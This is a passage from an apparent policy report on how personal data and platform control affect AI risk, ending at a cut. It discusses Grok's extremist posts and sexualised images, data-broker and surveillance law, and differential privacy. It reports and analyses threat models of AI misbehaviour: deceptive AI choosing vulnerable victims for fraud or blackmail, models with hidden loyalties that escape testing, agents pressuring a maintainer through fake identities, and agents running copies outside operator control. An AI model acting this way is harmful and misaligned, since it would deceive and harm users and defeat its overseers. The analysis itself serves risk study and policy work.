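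Another commenter, who had worked on ad targeting, said most people fall into groups that respond similarly. An AI could then learn about a cautious person from millions of similar people who don't protect their data, so being cautious would give that person little protection. The reward model supports this objection, because it learned from strangers which replies work. The same method could give a deceptive AI a general understanding of human weaknesses.

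The argument is stronger if the data helps an AI choose its victims. The experiments on profiles assigned participants at random and tested whether tailoring improved the message. They didn't let the AI search for the people easiest to mislead, or wait until someone was frightened or short of money. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the worst behaviour depended on recognising the vulnerable 2%. A platform's records could identify some such people before a conversation began. Advertisers can already use labels for payday loans, bankruptcy and divorce, and these would help an AI plan a fraud for the same reason they would help a human fraudster.

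Personal records might also help an AI commit fraud or blackmail. A fraudulent message is more convincing if it mentions the victim's bank and a purchase they made yesterday, and a search history could contain material for blackmail. Experiments on political opinions provide little evidence about either. To hide dangerous behaviour from its developers, however, an AI would mainly need to know how they test it, which their shopping records won't reveal.

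### The missing experiments

Hardly any of this research uses the kind of data a platform may hold, such as years of searches, purchases and viewing times. Researchers have mostly given models a few survey answers. Few studies have tested even simple personalisation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly personalised the messages. Most of the reviewed studies tested a single exposure, such as having participants rate one message.

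Technical work on long histories is more advanced. *LUNAR* (2026) is a benchmark that gives models a user's behaviour logs and scores how well they tailor their advice. In one example, the model combines records from different parts of a person's life. It warns the user about airport security because they have a flight and bought a spray, and it offers tips for travelling with children because they chose a family room. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) deals with predicting which messages will persuade a particular user. A model that can do both might well be more manipulative than the ones in the experiments so far, but neither task measures whether anyone changes their mind.

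A proper test would recruit people who agree to share a year of their records. Some would talk to a model that had their full history, some to one that had only their age and political party, and the rest to one that had no information about them. The conversations would continue for several weeks, and researchers would record what people bought or did as well as what they said. They would also let the model choose whom to approach and when, since the records seem most likely to matter for those choices.

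Platforms could run such an experiment most easily, because they already have the records and constantly test changes on their users. But they have little reason to publish the results. A commenter on the LessWrong essay recalled that Facebook was attacked for publishing an experiment on its users' emotions, while companies that keep their tests private attract no such attention.

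## Does control of channels to billions of users make harmful AI easier to run?

A company that has trained a model still has to get people to use it. OpenAI had to attract visitors to a new website when it released ChatGPT, whereas Meta could put its assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, which billions of people already used. Owning such a channel can greatly increase the number of people a harmful model affects, even though it doesn't make the model more capable. The best evidence comes from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Grok posts much of its output publicly, so outsiders could count it.

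### What a platform adds to a finished model

Many people never change an app's default settings. If a company puts a button for its assistant beside the search bar, it will get users who would never have looked for a chatbot. They don't need to sign up because they already have accounts. If the company also lets the assistant read messages and see contacts, the assistant can write to a user's friends from an account they trust.

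The company can also change the assistant for everyone at once. Chatbot operators use a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. An engineer can edit the prompt to change every later conversation without retraining the model or asking users to install an update.

A platform also has enough computing power to serve all its users, though an outsider could probably afford that too. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes one reply of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, to each of a billion people. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token, the work is

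2 × 10^11 × 400 × 10^9 = 8 × 10^22 FLOP

The 129,000 H100s in Meta's five emptied data centres would finish generating the replies in under two hours at 10% of peak speed, a cautious assumption for chips that answer users. Renting the same amount of chip time at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $670,000. A rich campaign could pay that, but it would still need a way to show the replies to a billion people who hadn't asked for them.

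Outsiders can buy some of this reach through ads. In December 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram had shown scam ads billions of times in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. Some of the ads used AI-generated material to impersonate public figures. The Commission also said Meta had failed to adapt its systems to detect fake accounts that posted such ads in bulk, often automatically. Meta can still contest the findings. Unlike the platform's owner, an outsider has to pay for each ad slot and may lose the account at any time.

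### Grok's extremist posts in July 2025

Grok has its own account on X. When a user mentions it in a thread, it can read the earlier posts and reply in public. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and also owned X during the events described here.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Late on 7 July, the company updated code that handles posts before they reach the model, and accidentally brought back some old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the instructions that xAI blamed, which were to not worry about offending people, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to keep the reply engaging. As a result, Grok tended to add more hatred to threads that were already full of it.

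On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some replies contained Nazi references that no user had asked for. The faulty update ran for 16 hours before xAI stopped the public replies, though people could still talk to Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The company then removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

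xAI said the fault was independent of the language model. But on 12 July Musk complained that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt and that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model, in a post quoted by Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). Both explanations could be partly right. Instructions to copy the tone of a thread can bring out hateful language, but only if the model has learned to write it.

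Grok imitated extremist posts in X threads, and X published Grok's replies to other users. In a private chatbot, the same instructions might have made the model echo an extremist user, but nobody else would have seen the reply.

### The sexualised images of winter 2025 to 2026

In late December 2025, many X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* for the New York Times.

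Two campaigning organisations also analysed the images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the counts. AI Forensics, a non-profit group in Paris, studied images from an earlier period, and Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports its results.

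| Analysis | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images from 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 of about 4.6 million images, from 29 December into the second week of January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |
| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, 25 December–1 January | 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire"; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

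All three analyses used AI to classify images, and the Times also checked a selection by hand. Even its cautious estimate comes to more than 8,000 sexualised images an hour.

CCDH's estimate for children is less certain because its sample contained only 101 images of them. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the software may also have misjudged some ages. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that there were "at least" 23,000, but that is CCDH's central estimate, not a minimum. CCDH also counted people in swimwear as sexualised, whether or not they had agreed to the picture, so its estimate of 3 million is not a count of victims.

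X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. A week later, X said nobody could use the account to create images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app or website. In June 2026, Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

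Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days of the surge and restored access within weeks. Malaysia did so after X added safeguards. The British regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is examining whether X met its duties under the Online Safety Act, which include assessing the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to the service. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

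In October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open. The European Commission was also still investigating when Vergnolle wrote in December. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that same week.

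### What did integration with X add?

People could make fake sexual images long before Grok. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest websites for them, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok posted far more images than that in nine days, although a video takes more work than an edited photograph. X also carried promotions for other tools that make such images. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes a post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes, and argues that the problem on the platform goes well beyond Grok.

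X added convenience and publicity. The photographs were already on X, and anyone could ask Grok to alter one by replying to the post. Grok then published the result in the same thread, where the woman pictured and her followers could see it. Other users could also learn from each image how to make their own.

The changes in volume suggest that Grok's integration into X mattered. Grok's daily output rose about fourteenfold after Musk's post, and Conger and colleagues link the surge to that post rather than to a better model. Output fell sharply when X restricted access, even though people could still make sexual images in the Grok app. But these figures count only images posted on X. Some users probably moved to the app or other tools, so we don't know how much abuse the integration caused overall. It is much clearer that X made the abuse public.

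### Could a few people use models and channels to entrench their power?

Musk controlled both the model and the channel, as the heads of Google and Meta do. Critics worry that people in this position could use AI to gain political power that nobody could take away. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe an extreme version, in which a small group uses advanced AI to overthrow a government or stay in power illegally. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

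Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and these people can refuse. *AI-enabled coups* warns that advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. People plotting a coup could make AI workers loyal to one leader, or build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust. They could also keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and attack computer networks.

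Platform assets support some parts of this argument much better than others:

| What the plotters need | What a platform could contribute | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements for soldiers and officials | Very little | AI that can do those jobs, and machines to carry out the physical ones |
| AI workers loyal to one leader | Central control over instructions and updates | Agents reliable enough to run large institutions |
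| Hidden loyalties | A way to put one altered model on many devices at once | A model that can hide its loyalty from testers |
| Exclusive access to powerful AI | Money, chips and a large audience | AI better than top human experts at weapons design, strategy or hacking |

Grok's history shows how easily somebody can redirect an existing assistant. In May 2025 xAI said that an unauthorised change to the system prompt had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. But people noticed almost immediately, as they did in July. To be useful to plotters, a secret loyalty would have to survive testing and months of ordinary use, then take effect when they needed it, and having a large audience doesn't help them achieve that.

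A platform owner could also favour political allies without attempting a coup, which wouldn't require AI better than human experts. The owner could have an assistant praise one party or leave out a scandal, day after day, so that the influence on users didn't wear off. Rival sources and users' freedom to leave would limit the effect, and no one has measured how much political control an owner could gain this way. An AI company could do this without owning an older social network, because ChatGPT now has its own large audience.

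Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a slower route to extreme concentration of power. A polycrisis is a group of crises that make one another worse. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that AI could cause several harms whose combined effect, H, is much greater than the sum of the harms each would cause alone:

H ≫ h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

His main reason is that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, and repeated attacks can exhaust the institutions that respond to them. Wealthy people may be too well protected to see the need for action, while disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Eventually, a few people or companies might hold nearly all the power. Humans might instead hand over most decisions to AI systems that pursue crude targets such as economic growth, or a weakened society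 might be unable to stop AI from seizing control.

Bales assumes that power is initially divided among many people and institutions and that change is slow enough for humans to follow. His argument does not require AI to surpass the best human experts at the start, but he assumes that it will improve rapidly and spread through the economy and the military. Platform assets are mainly relevant to his concerns about surveillance and disinformation, and have little to do with job losses or biological weapons.

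He sets aside AI's benefits and argues only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study. He acknowledges that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so far.

The Grok images are a small example of institutions struggling to keep up. Irish police had opened 244 investigations by early March, and Ofcom had still not finished its investigation in October. But some governments acted within days, and X cut the number of images within two weeks, so the institutions were slow rather than overwhelmed. A scandal about one kind of harm also can't show whether several harms would multiply.

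### AI agents that act without permission

An AI agent can also cause harm without being told to. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. A maintainer decides which changes go into a program, so a maintainer who gives in can affect everyone who installs it. The finding shows that agents can use this tactic, but not how often they would use it in ordinary work.

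People have used the same tactic without owning a platform. In 2022 several accounts, which security researchers suspect were fake, complained about slow progress on XZ Utils, a compression program used in many Linux systems. Its overworked maintainer gradually gave more responsibility to a helpful volunteer, who later hid a back door in the software.

No published study has tested whether platform accounts and personal data would make such attacks worse, so any answer is an inference. Old accounts with real friends and years of posts would probably be more convincing than new ones. An assistant that can send messages for its users could also send them from the accounts of the maintainer's colleagues. Systems that look for fake accounts might miss this, because the accounts would be genuine. But the assistant would first have to get around the limits on its access, and the colleagues might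 notice messages they hadn't written.

Maintainers often work in public under their own names, so an agent could usually identify them without a platform's records. Personal data could help it find a maintainer's employer or learn that he was ill or short of money. As with fraud, stored data would probably help more with choosing whom to approach.

### Who can switch the system off?

Central control also has an important safety advantage, because the operator can watch for misuse, correct a fault for everyone and turn the system off if necessary. xAI stopped Grok's public replies on the day the extremist posts appeared. Suppliers can sometimes intervene too, as Microsoft did when it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit.

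Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can release a safer version, but users can keep running the old one. An open-weight model without a platform might reach fewer people at first than one deployed through a platform, but remain in harmful use for longer. An agent with access to the weights and enough rented computers could also run copies that its original operator doesn't control.

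The ability to intervene only helps if the operator wants to use it. X took more than a week to limit Grok's image generation, even though women were publicly objecting. On 6 January, during the surge, X's head of product said that the previous days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and other events may have contributed, but a company has less reason to stop something that attracts users. If the owner is the person misusing the system, the ability to intervene is not a safeguard, because the owner decides whether to shut the system off.

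Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing control through independent checks for secret loyalties, access to frontier systems for several parties, and more than one supplier for the AI that governments rely on. Regulators can also put pressure on an operator, but the law doesn't cover every chatbot. Britain's Online Safety Act applies only to services with certain features, such as letting users interact with one another or searching the web, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. A private chatbot could fall outside the Act even if it runs the same model as a chatbot on a social network.

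Outsiders would also find it harder to monitor a private assistant. Marsh says X blocked his organisation's research into sexualised images, even though most posts there are public. If an assistant gave harmful advice in millions of private messages, the operator might be the only one able to see the pattern.

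## Would limits on collecting, selling and training on personal data reduce the risk?

Limits on personal data can do the most to reduce the risk of AI being used to find and follow people, because that depends most on such data. They can do little about biological or hacking risks, where the dangerous knowledge comes from papers and code. They also would not prevent AI persuasion, since a model can persuade people without a profile of them. A location record may pass from a phone to an ad exchange, a broker, a government and perhaps a model, with different laws applying along the way. Limits on collection prevent the most harm because they stop the record from being created, so nobody can later sell, steal or demand it.

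### Collecting less

Data minimisation means a company may collect and keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required this since 2018. Personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, and regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

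In October 2024 the EU's highest court applied the rule to Meta, in a case brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. It held that a social network can't use all the data it holds about a person for advertising without limiting how long it uses the data or distinguishing between types of data. The court didn't say how many months of data would be acceptable.

The GDPR has probably reduced the amount of data that companies hold. In a 2024 working paper, the economist Mert Demirer and colleagues found that two years after the law took effect, European firms stored about 26% less data in the cloud than comparable American firms. But the ad auctions continued. ICCL estimated in 2022 that they still broadcast data about Europeans half as often as about Americans, and the law may not explain the whole gap. Enforcement has also been slow. In February 2022, Belgium's regulator ruled that the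 industry's standard system for recording consent to these auctions broke the law. A Brussels court upheld the core of the ruling and a fine of only €250,000 in May 2025.

The United States has no general federal equivalent, though around twenty states have passed privacy laws. Most of these laws limit companies to the purposes they disclose, so a weather app can collect location for advertising if its privacy notice mentions advertising. Maryland's stricter law allows a company to collect only what it reasonably needs to provide the product or service the person requested, and bans the sale of sensitive data, including precise location. The app could use a phone's location for the forecast but couldn't sell it. The law has applied to companies' handling of data only since April 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge it by.

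California has begun to enforce its own limit on the purposes for which companies may use personal data. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay the state $1.55 million. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that the site had given advertisers the titles of articles people were reading, some of which suggested the reader had a particular disease.

A rule like Maryland's, applied nationally, would probably do more than any other data law to reduce mass tracking. It would also deny fraudsters some of the details that make their messages convincing. It wouldn't stop a platform from collecting data that its service needs, such as the messages in an inbox.

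### Stopping sales

Most people have never heard of the data brokers that hold their information, so they can't ask them to delete it. California's Delete Act of 2023 requires brokers to register with the state each year. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send a single deletion request to all registered brokers through a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform.

Brokers have had to act on the requests since 1 August 2026. Every 45 days they must check the list and delete the data they hold on the people who have asked, and they must keep deleting any new data they receive about those people. The penalty is $200 per request per day, so a broker that ignored 10,000 requests for a month would owe about $60 million. Independent audits start in 2028.

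Before August the state mainly punished brokers for failing to register, and the fines were small. In January 2026 it fined Datamasters $45,000. The Texas company had sold lists of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and drug addiction.

The Delete Act protects people who use its website to request deletion, which could matter a great deal to a journalist or judge with reason to fear being followed. It will do less against mass scanning, because most people never make such requests. It also exempts data that a company collects directly from its own customers, so Google and Meta can keep their records. And a broker that knows a phone only by its advertising identifier can't match it to a request unless the person supplies the identifier.

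The FTC instead restricts individual brokers. It has no specific law on location data, so it relies on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. In 2024 it took action against X-Mode, InMarket, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. The orders commonly forbid using or selling data about visits to sensitive places, such as clinics and churches, and require the company to delete data it obtained without proper consent.

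These FTC orders take effect faster than a new law, but they bind only the companies named in them. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. A competitor can therefore keep selling similar data until the FTC investigates it too.

### Transfers to hostile states

Two American rules are meant to keep personal data away from hostile governments. One, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, forbids data brokers to sell or otherwise provide sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The ban covers even a single person's record. But it applies only to companies that didn't collect the data directly from the person, so it doesn't cover an app that gathers locations from its own users.

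The Justice Department's rule, which took effect in April 2025, covers apps as well as brokers and adds Cuba and Venezuela to the list of countries. It implements the February 2024 executive order on foreign access to Americans' data. The rule applies once a company's dealings with a foreign party over twelve months involve more than a set amount of data:

| Data about Americans | Threshold |
|---|---|
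| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other detailed biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or voice patterns | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name joined to an advertising identifier | 100,000 people |

Above these levels, the rule bans sales of data to the listed countries and to people and companies under their control. It allows some other dealings, such as hiring a Chinese software supplier, if the American company follows security requirements. Anonymised and encrypted data also count towards the thresholds, which is sensible because researchers have often re-identified people in anonymised data. The rule covers location data from listed government sites in any amount.

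Even so, a limit of 1,000 devices is generous for location data. In the experiment by Thees and colleagues, agents correctly named 42% of people from three weeks of simulated phone locations. At that rate, if an app sold the location histories of 1,000 phones, agents could name about 420 of the owners. The number might be lower in the United States, because the agents in the experiment used a Swiss register of buildings.

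Khlaaf and colleagues objected in 2024 that the executive order restricted data but not the AI models trained on it. The final rule partly meets that objection. In one of its examples, a chatbot trained on Americans' health records can reproduce them when prompted. Licensing it to a company under Chinese control counts as a prohibited sale of data if the seller knew or should have known that the chatbot could reveal the records. An open-weight model is harder to police, because anyone can download it.

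Both rules are difficult to enforce when a buyer hides behind a company in another country. EPIC and ICCL Enforce have accused Google of breaking the 2024 law through its ad auctions. In February 2026 the FTC sent letters to 13 data brokers reminding them of the law, a mild step given that each violation can carry a penalty of more than $50,000. Even if well enforced, the rules would mainly reduce foreign espionage and blackmail, and would do nothing about domestic surveillance.

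### Government purchases

Security agencies are exempt from many of these rules. The GDPR doesn't cover national security, the Justice Department's rule exempts official US government business, and the FTC's order against Gravy Analytics allows some uses of sensitive location data for national security and law enforcement.

In the United States, agencies can also avoid needing a warrant by buying data. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, but courts long held that people lose this protection for information they give to a third party such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for location records held by phone companies. The campaigning group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) explains that the court didn't think customers had shared their location voluntarily, because modern life is hardly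 possible without a phone.

Agencies have read the ruling as covering records they force a company to hand over, but not records they buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it didn't think it needed a warrant for purchased data. A 1986 law stops phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it doesn't cover the brokers who may obtain similar records. EPIC (2026) notes that federal privacy laws generally don't regulate the sale of personal data to government agencies, a gap campaigners call the data broker loophole.

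According to the Brennan Center for Justice (2026), a working group commissioned by the intelligence director's office warned that no one in the intelligence agencies knew precisely what data the agencies had bought or how they used it.

The main proposal to close the loophole is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would bar law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. It passed the House of Representatives 219 to 199 in April 2024 but stalled in the Senate (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data*, 2026). Montana passed its own version in 2025.

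Several bills in the current Congress include similar language, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026, which would stop federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog POGO, lists it with the SAFE Act and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act, and argues that AI makes closing the loophole more urgent. None of the three had become law by early December 2026, and unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January.

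The Biden administration opposed the 2024 bill, saying that the exceptions were too narrow to work and that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy and use the same information. The second point is true, because the bill restricts what agencies may buy but not what brokers may collect. The objection is a good reason to restrict sales to everyone, but a weaker reason to let the government keep buying, because private companies can't arrest or deport people.

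A purchase ban would reduce the US government's surveillance of Americans, including location searches like those ICE runs with Webloc. It would do nothing about tracking by foreign states. Agencies could also keep using tax, health and immigration records that other departments already hold, unless separate laws stopped them.

### The fight over Section 702

Supporters of a purchase ban have tried to attach it to the larger debate over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. An agency gives a company such as Google a foreigner's email address, and the company must hand over messages to and from that address. Agencies also scan traffic entering and leaving the United States for the same identifiers. A special court approves the program's rules for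 a year at a time.

Section 702 surveillance had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In the last published count, from 2011, the agencies were collecting more than 250 million communications a year. *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026) estimates that the total is now close to a billion, because the number of targets has more than tripled since 2013. This estimate is rough and assumes that the average target sends and receives about as much as before. Goitein works at the Brennan Center, which campaigns for changes to the law.

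The agencies collect some Americans' messages because Americans write to foreigners. They can then search the database for a particular American's messages without a warrant. Critics want to change how these searches work, but most accept that the agencies may target foreigners.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. The special court had reportedly approved the programme for a year in March, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The Brennan Center calculates that they last until 17 March 2027. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial fall in the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew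 Section 702?*

Congress has tried and failed to renew the programme this year. In April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it until 2029 with more checks on FBI searches, though an official summary of the bill lists no warrant requirement. In June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill.

Some supporters of Section 702 now want to add its renewal to the defence bill that Congress normally passes every year. In early December negotiators were still working on that bill, and party leaders were reportedly considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Existing funding ends on 11 December. Nobody had published a text that included the renewal. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee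 and a supporter of the programme, expects them to pass "a very different 702".

#### The agencies' case

*A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports a government figure that Section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily briefing. Clayton and two other senior officials have warned Congress that delay in renewing it would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad. Once the current orders run out, agencies would generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. For 350,000 targets, that would mean almost a thousand applications a day, and agencies would probably lack the required evidence for some legitimate targets.

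Officials also say that the FBI has improved. Its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Lawfare, a website on national security law, credits the bureau's better compliance to a 2024 reform law and the bureau's own changes. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee point out that an American's information enters the database only if a target is talking to or about that person.

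Supporters have also worried that communications companies might stop cooperating. Senator Mark Warner told The Washington Times (2026) that the companies had warned Congress they would not hand over data without legal protection. The Congressional Research Service found that companies remain protected under existing orders and that the court can still force them to comply. In a similar case in 2008, the court ruled that it could enforce orders after the law behind them had expired. The risk that companies will stop cooperating is therefore greater after March than before it.

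#### The critics' case

Goitein argues that the lower search figures are incomplete because the FBI failed to track searches made with one of its tools. She also notes that agents have searched for protesters, journalists and members of Congress without a proper basis. From 2018 to 2024, the law required the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' data in a small class of criminal cases, and she says the FBI never got one. In March 2026 the special court objected to search filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the required approvals, according to a WIRED report that Banner and Backbone cites.

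The drop in recorded searches is so large that some of it is probably real. But the agencies' best figure, the 60%, measures the value of collecting foreigners' messages, which would continue under a warrant rule, so it doesn't answer the main complaint. To defend warrantless searches, the agencies would have to show how often a search for an American produced something vital that they couldn't have obtained with a warrant or an emergency exception. They do have a reasonable argument about speed. An agent trying to warn the American victim of a foreign hacker may have no evidence that the victim committed a crime, so a warrant could be hard to get.

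#### Two routes to the same people

Goitein points out that changing Section 702 alone would leave agencies free to buy data. Bought data would only partly replace what they collect under Section 702, because brokers can sell someone's movements and browsing history but don't normally sell the text of their emails. Agencies could still use it to work out whom a person met, though, and a limit on purchases alone would still let them read messages collected under Section 702.

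A warrant rule would protect only Americans and permanent residents. The government could still collect data on foreigners who use American platforms, so decisions about storage and encryption matter to them. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* gives the example of the messaging service Signal. When a grand jury in a criminal case demanded a user's records in 2026, Signal could provide only the date the account was created and the date it last connected.

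### Limits on training data

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that directly specify what personal data a developer may train on. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" of pictures from the internet or security cameras. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue.

The ban is aimed at companies such as Clearview AI, an American firm that collected billions of faces from the web and sold searches of them to police. European regulators had already fined Clearview under the GDPR, including a Dutch fine of €30.5 million in 2024, but the company denied that they had any authority over it. The new ban may run into the same problem. It also doesn't cover military and national security systems, or collections of pictures not used to recognise people. It should make face search less common, but only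 among companies that do business in Europe.

The EU is moving towards explicitly allowing developers to train AI on other personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to say that developers can do this without consent if their "legitimate interests" outweigh the harm to the people concerned. People would have an unconditional right to object. Developers could also leave some sensitive data in a training set if removing it would take disproportionate effort. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to the proposal.

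Developers already do much of this. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, a Cologne court refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts and accepted its claim of legitimate interests. The proposal would therefore make training that already happens legally safer. Since public posts probably add little to dangerous capabilities, the change matters more for privacy than for the risk from frontier models.

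#### Keeping personal data out of foundation models

Khlaaf and colleagues recommend that policymakers treat personal information in training data as a national security risk and consider removing it from commercial foundation models. They would extend restrictions on data transfers to models trained on that data. They also suggest limiting the sharing of personal data with third parties for intelligence purposes, and building separate models for military use whose developers can trace every source of data.

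Some argue that controls applied after training come too late. They also compare personal data with information about weapons, which developers already treat as dangerous.

In Wen and Li's experiment, a filter that perfectly excluded personal data from training would have removed most of the models' ability to name people from memory. But models with web search did much better, and the pages they found would still be online. A filter also wouldn't affect records that an agency supplies later. The proposal would therefore make identification a little harder for someone with no search engine, but would hinder an intelligence service much less.

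Excluding all personal information from training would also be difficult. Khlaaf and colleagues define personal information as anything that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, so most news reports, court judgments and history books contain it. A model that had never read about named people couldn't explain an election. A narrower rule against training on home addresses, phone numbers, leaked databases and anything bought from a data broker would remove the records most useful to a stalker or a spy, with much smaller drawbacks. Filtering out specialist biology, as *Deep Ignorance* did, addresses a different danger and needs no privacy law.

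### Differential privacy

Developers can also train on personal data in a way that limits what the model learns from any one record. Differential privacy gives this idea an exact meaning. Take two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

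The number ε limits how much the extra record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. A larger ε means weaker privacy, and if both numbers are 0, the record has no effect.

In the usual training method, the developer calculates how each example should change the model's parameters and shrinks any change above a fixed size. The developer then adds up the changes from a large batch and adds random noise before updating the model. The noise hides the contribution of any single example, but it also hides some of what the model was supposed to learn.

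In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. Google trained it from scratch with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record in the training data can affect the model. It set ε to at most 2 and δ to about one in ten billion, so including a given record could make a particular result at most about 7.4 (e²) times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance set by δ. When Google's researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data, they found no sign that it had memorised what came next.

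VaultGemma was also much weaker than an ordinary model of its size. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, it scored about 11%, compared with about 40% for Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters. On an easy set of school science questions, it scored about 52%, compared with 73% for Gemma 3. The two models differ in other ways, so the privacy protections may not account for the whole gap. Google said VaultGemma was about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

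The guarantee is also limited because it covers each 1,024-token sequence in VaultGemma's training data, not each person. If someone's address appears in ten sequences, the limit on the sequences' combined effect rises to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is no protection in practice. Differential privacy best protects private individuals who appear once, such as patients in a medical dataset. It protects a politician or activist mentioned on thousands of pages much less, and it doesn't protect someone whose records a user pastes into the prompt.

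A company is unlikely to use this method for a whole frontier model because of the loss of accuracy. It's more practical for a recommender, or for a final stage of training on customers' conversations, when the model has already learned its general knowledge from other text.

### Removing data after training

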